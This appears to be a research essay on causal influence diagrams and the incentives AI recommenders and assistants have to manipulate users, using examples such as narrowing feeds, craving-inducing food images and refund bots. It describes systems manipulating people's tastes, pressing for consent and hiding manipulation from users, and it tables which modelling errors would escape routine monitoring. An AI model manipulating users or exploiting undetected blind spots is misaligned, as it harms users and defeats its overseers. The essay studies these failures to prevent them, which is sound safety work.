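Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if the mechanism of every non-decision variable is independent of the other mechanisms. They consider this assumption reasonable in many settings, but it is doubtful for any score that a company fits to the behaviour of people its system has already influenced.

### One node for two states of mind

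A diagram can also represent the right part of a person too coarsely. Suppose a food-delivery assistant earns a point for each order. It can tell a user what is in a dish, so she learns that the dish suits her diet, or it can show her close-ups until she craves it. She orders with probability 0.2 if the assistant does neither, 0.5 if it informs her and 0.6 if it makes her crave the dish. The modeller draws a single node, "wants the dish".

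| How the designers treat her state | Inform her | Show close-ups |
|---|---|---|
| One node, free to use | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One node, delicate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two nodes, only the craving delicate | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If a single node combines her informed belief with her craving, the assistant induces a craving when the node is free to use, and has no reason to tell her anything useful when the node is delicate. No choice of baseline fixes this. Only a diagram that separates the belief from the craving rewards the assistant for informing her and not for the close-ups.

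### People who anticipate, resist or consent

Most of the diagrams so far treat the person as a mechanism that responds to what the system does. People also learn how a system behaves and plan around it.

Suppose a company's support bot handles refund requests and tries to keep costs down. Granting a request costs 10, while refusing costs 12 on average because some customers dispute the decision. In a diagram of one request, the customer asks before the bot replies, so no path runs from the reply to the request. The criterion therefore rules out a control incentive on requests, and a bot that takes each request as given will grant it.

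But customers talk to one another. If people know the bot grants refunds, 20 ask each month, at a total cost of 200. If they know it refuses, 5 ask, at a total cost of 60. A company that compares whole policies by their monthly cost will choose the bot that refuses, and this will discourage customers with good claims as well as bad ones. Carey warns that when someone observes a system's policy and responds strategically, the policy can affect that person's behaviour by a route the original diagram doesn't show.

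People may also resist manipulation. Suppose a user notices that her feed has become repetitive and looks for other topics herself, so that the probability of her second click after a narrowing item is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The narrowing item then averages 1.1 clicks, and the recommender no longer gains by choosing it over another item. A diagram that treats her as passive would overstate the danger to her. It would also miss a new incentive to keep her from noticing, since the recommender gets 0.2 more clicks if she doesn't.

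Consent requires the person to make a decision, and a diagram that treats the person as passive has no node for that decision. The diagram can therefore have the same arrows whether a smoker asked for coaching or was conditioned without noticing. A modeller could add her decision and reward the system only for changes she agreed to. Her agreement would then lie on a path to the reward, so the system would have an incentive to get it, perhaps by pressing her the way websites press visitors to accept cookies.

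### The boundary between usable and delicate states

Even a complete diagram doesn't determine which states a system may use, and Farquhar and colleagues call that choice a complicated ethical decision. In their simulated news feed, the system was free to use users' loyalty. But on a real platform, one person may return every night because the articles are good and another because she can't stop. If the system is free to use loyalty, a path-specific objective gives the system full credit for both.

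Once the designers discover the habit, they face the same question. If they regard it as ordinary engagement and let the recommender use it, the narrowing item still scores 1.25. The diagram is now accurate and the proof is valid, but the recommender behaves as it did when nobody knew about the habit. Designers can also make the opposite mistake and protect a state that the person wants the system to change, such as a smoker's cravings.

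A single change of mind can also involve both usable and delicate states. A reader who learns that a local factory is closing may change her vote as a result. If the designers treat her knowledge as usable and her politics as delicate, they have to work out what she would click on if she knew about the closure but it had not affected her politics.

### How the methods fail

The table shows how these four errors affect the main methods for removing the incentive. "Silent" means the system's score and routine tests would look normal, "gradual" means a small error does little harm at first, and "noticeable" means ordinary monitoring could reveal the problem. The entries are inferences from the examples, not experimental results.

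| Method | Omitted variable or path | Merged node | Passive person | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward optimization | Silent: a habit that keeps her scrolling raises predicted clicks | Silent: the frozen model records a craving as a taste | Noticeable: actual clicks drift away from predicted ones | Silent: gains through states left free look legitimate |
| Decoupled approval | Gradual: bias grows as influence shifts ratings more unevenly | Noticeable: she can rate information and close-ups separately | Silent: a strategic rating looks like an honest one | Gradual: each misjudged action causes its own error |
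| Path-specific objectives | Silent: the habit raises the score | Noticeable if the node is delicate, since useful help disappears; otherwise silent | Noticeable in part: the simulator mispredicts what people do | Silent: the proof holds for either boundary |
| Direct learning | Silent: answers given under pressure pass for sincere ones | Silent: a craving counts as evidence of a preference | Gradual: her answers still help if they lean the right way | Noticeable: treating a passing taste as permanent leads to surprising answers |

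Failures of current-reward optimization and path-specific objectives go unnoticed more often because their errors tend to produce high scores, which a company takes as a sign of success. Decoupled approval handles some errors better because it needs no diagram of the person's mind. It depends instead on how influence corrupts ratings and on whether the approver understands the proposed action. Its gradual errors can also become severe past a threshold, as in the flattery example.

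Direct learning can also fail when the preferences the system considers don't include what the person wants. If a music assistant considers only pop and jazz, it can't discover that its user wants silence. Her answers only shift the odds between the two genres, so it plays one regardless. Carey notes that an assistant of this kind with an inaccurate prior may ignore her instructions, including those meant to correct it.

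### Why predicting behaviour is not enough

Two diagrams can predict the same behaviour but imply different incentives, so checking a diagram against what people do may not show whether it has the incentives right. Carey gives an abstract example that fits a feed. Let $D = 1$ if the feed is narrow and $W = 1$ if the user's tastes are narrow, and suppose her tastes always copy the feed. If her clicks equal $W + D$, the system has a control incentive on her tastes, but if they equal $2D$, it has none. Either way, a varied feed gets 0 clicks and a narrow one gets 2, so records from any number of policies fit both diagrams equally well.

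*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a more general form of the problem. A wrong graph supports predictions from observed variables just as well as the true one if the two are *Markov equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and others that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

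An intervention could show which diagram is correct in Carey's example. If an experimenter broadened the user's tastes while keeping her feed narrow, she would click once if the first diagram is correct and twice if the second is. Kenton and colleagues use a systematic version of this test, called *leave-one-out* discovery. To test whether an arrow runs from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, changes the first, and sees whether the second responds.

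Testing a diagram's arrows by experiment is easier in software than with people. A diagram with ten two-valued variables has 90 possible arrows, and testing one of them can require up to 256 settings of the other variables. More efficient methods exist, but any intervention requires a clear procedure for setting the variable. A company can test the effects of its own decisions by randomizing which posts people see. But nobody knows how to set a person's tastes without also changing her mood, beliefs and habits, and it would often be wrong to try.

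*Causal discovery* algorithms try to infer the graph from data. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) warns that they often identify the graph only partially and that people easily read too much into the result. Choices made before the analysis, such as how to divide a scale into categories or which variables to exclude, can also change the graph. The paper recommends letting AI agents help with the workflow but not treating their suggestions as causal evidence. A plausible diagram of a user proposed by a language model is therefore a hypothesis to test.

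### Testing whether the system adapts

It may be easier to test the system than the person. Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse that can step left or right on ice to reach some cheese. If the ice usually made it slide the opposite way, and it had time to learn this, it would step in the other direction. A recommender can be tested in a similar way:

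1. Train the recommender on simulated users.
2. Change only how the users' tastes respond to posts, and train it again.
3. Compare its recommendations. If they differ, the recommender adapts to its effect on tastes.

The second round of training is essential because a recommender with fixed parameters can't adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore often treat the training process as part of the agent. For a commercial feed, the agent should also include the company's process for choosing between versions.

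The original two-click recommender fails this test because it switches to the varied item once the narrowing item no longer narrows tastes. With the path-specific objective and the unknown habit, the narrowing item scores 1.25 whether or not tastes change, so the recommender passes. It fails only if the experimenter removes the habit, and an experimenter who doesn't know about the habit has no reason to remove it.

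Kenton and colleagues prove that their full procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change and that the experimenter can impose any rule for how a variable responds to its causes. The second assumption largely limits the guarantee to simulations. The procedure also fails in an assistance game, where it represents the person and the assistant as a single agent because they share a goal.

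### Choosing the right level of detail

A modeller cannot draw every thought a person has, so they have to merge some thoughts into coarser variables. Under the theory of *causal abstraction*, a coarse variable is sound if all the detailed ways of producing any given value of it have the same effects on the rest of the coarse diagram.

In the food-delivery example, suppose a user who wants the dish because she knows it suits her has a 0.5 probability of ordering it again next week, while a user who only craved it has a 0.1 probability. "Wants the dish" then fails the condition, because its effect on later orders depends on how the assistant made the user want the dish. An experimenter could detect this by informing some users about the dish, showing close-ups of it to others, and comparing the later orders of those in each group who wanted it.

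If users whom the assistant informed and users in whom it induced a craving both ordered again with probability 0.5, a node that merged the two groups would pass the test of causal abstraction, which is whether the coarse diagram predicts the right effects. The designers would still have reason to separate the groups, because a distinction can matter morally without changing any effect in the diagram.

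Merging can also correct a mistake. Kenton and colleagues discuss an *actor-critic* system, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor acts on those predictions. A modeller might draw only the critic as an agent, whose goal is to predict accurately. The diagram then shows no control incentive on the state of the world or the reward, although the system as a whole clearly acts to influence both. If the modeller treats the actor and critic as one agent, the incentive appears. Kenton and colleagues leave a general account of how to merge nodes in such diagrams to future work.

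### Drawing the person as a second agent

A modeller can use a *causal game*, a causal influence diagram with several agents, to represent people who respond strategically. In the refund example, the customer would have her own decision node for whether to ask and a utility node for the money and effort. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that analysts usually solve causal games by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others.

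According to Carey, a diagram that treats the person as a second agent can rule out an incentive that a single-agent diagram admits, because assuming that she responds in her own interest limits what she might do. It can also admit incentives that a single-agent diagram rules out, because her response to the policy can create them. Carey leaves a full analysis to future work.

People also differ in ways that the system can't see. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe *Bayesian games* for such cases, in which each player has a private type and the others have beliefs about it. Suppose some users notice a narrowing feed and resist it. With the numbers above, the narrowing item averages $1.3 - 0.2q$ clicks, where $q$ is the share who notice, so it beats the varied item as long as fewer than half of users notice. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete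 Information MAIDs* (2025) deals with agents' beliefs about one another's beliefs.

These models need more input from the designer. Vonk and colleagues note that every type of game requires someone to find out the players' utilities or preferences. A modeller who draws a user as a second agent therefore has to specify what the user wants.

### How large an error would matter?

Designers who can't verify a diagram can at least calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the result. With tastes frozen and no habit, the varied item leads by 0.1 clicks, so an omitted effect larger than that would bring the manipulation back. They can then ask whether such an effect is plausible and, if it is, look for a design with a wider margin.

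In a longer feed, a smaller effect on each click is enough to matter. If showing the first item still loses only 0.1 clicks but 100 posts follow it, a habit that adds 0.002 to the probability of each later click gains 0.2 clicks in total, which outweighs the loss. Few experiments on people could detect an effect that small.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) offers some evidence that a rough model of people's responses can still help. It studies annotators who are supposed to check an AI system's output but may save effort by simply accepting it. Its method sets bonuses and audits using a model of the annotators' costs and utility. In a sensitivity analysis, annotators kept making an effort even when that model was wrong, and the method gave more precise estimates than methods that ignored their incentives. This suggests that designers who rely on ratings should account for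 raters' incentives even without a perfect theory of how raters behave.

### Recent experiments with wrong graphs

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 test what happens when a causal method uses an incorrect graph. None concerns the incentive to manipulate people, but they show which kinds of error tend to be dangerous.

Extra arrows mostly make conclusions more cautious. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) calculates limits on an effect's size. With the true graph, the outermost limits were 0.01 and 0.41. Adding one wrong arrow widened them to −0.23 and 0.59, and adding a second widened them to −0.35 and 0.67. The wider ranges still contained the correct one, but no longer showed whether the effect was positive.

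*Use What You Know* (2026) tests a model that accepts partial information about a graph. The model's performance fell quickly as more arrows pointed the wrong way, but only gradually when the researchers marked uncertain relationships as unknown. In a causal influence diagram, the closest way to mark a relationship as unknown is to draw the arrow.

Omissions from a diagram often do little harm on average. *Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) tests a method for deciding which causal effects researchers can calculate from data. When the graph was missing 30% of the hidden common causes, 96.4% of the effects the method judged calculable really were, and when it was missing 30% of the ordinary arrows, 99.1% were. In a simulation of traffic signals, cars and pedestrians, *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) found that leaving out an effect of signals on pedestrians hardly changed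 accuracy. It concludes that the damage depends on the graph, the question and the type of error.

These averages offer little reassurance to someone who relies on one particular arrow being absent. *CAFÉ* (2025) helps to explain why. It tests whether a machine learning model is still affected by data that its developers tried to remove, using a graph of the routes by which that could happen. When the researchers deleted the link to the most influential intermediate variable, the test still detected every model that retained some influence, because the data also affected those models through other routes. An omission could hide the influence only by removing every route in the graph.

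*CAFÉ* can detect an influence as long as one route remains in the graph. To guarantee that a system has no incentive to change a person, designers have to find and block every route, so the guarantee fails if they overlook even one habit. *CAFÉ* also identifies a coarse graph as the most realistic kind of error, which is probably true of diagrams of people too.

### Why draw the graph at all?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is often ambiguous or counterintuitive which nodes and arrows a diagram should have. Defenders of the diagrams can reply that a company that trains a recommender on clicks also makes assumptions about its users, and that a graph at least lets others see and dispute some of those assumptions. Because Everitt and colleagues had published a diagram of the frozen user model, Kenton and colleagues found the model's ambiguity and could name the dependence that the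 diagram left out.

The reply is strongest for arrows that designers control. Carey points out that experts sometimes know which variables affect which without knowing by how much, and that these relationships often follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective. The guarantee that Farquhar and colleagues give for MONA rests partly on such a relationship, because it depends on which rewards the training procedure uses to reinforce an action. Engineers can check this in the code, but they can't check there whether a user's tastes affect how long she keeps scrolling.

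Missing arrows are also easier to notice in a graph than missing nodes. Anyone who looks at the recommender diagram can ask why no arrow connects two of its variables, but nothing in it shows that the habit is missing. Its designers could argue at length about how tastes affect clicks without anyone mentioning habits.
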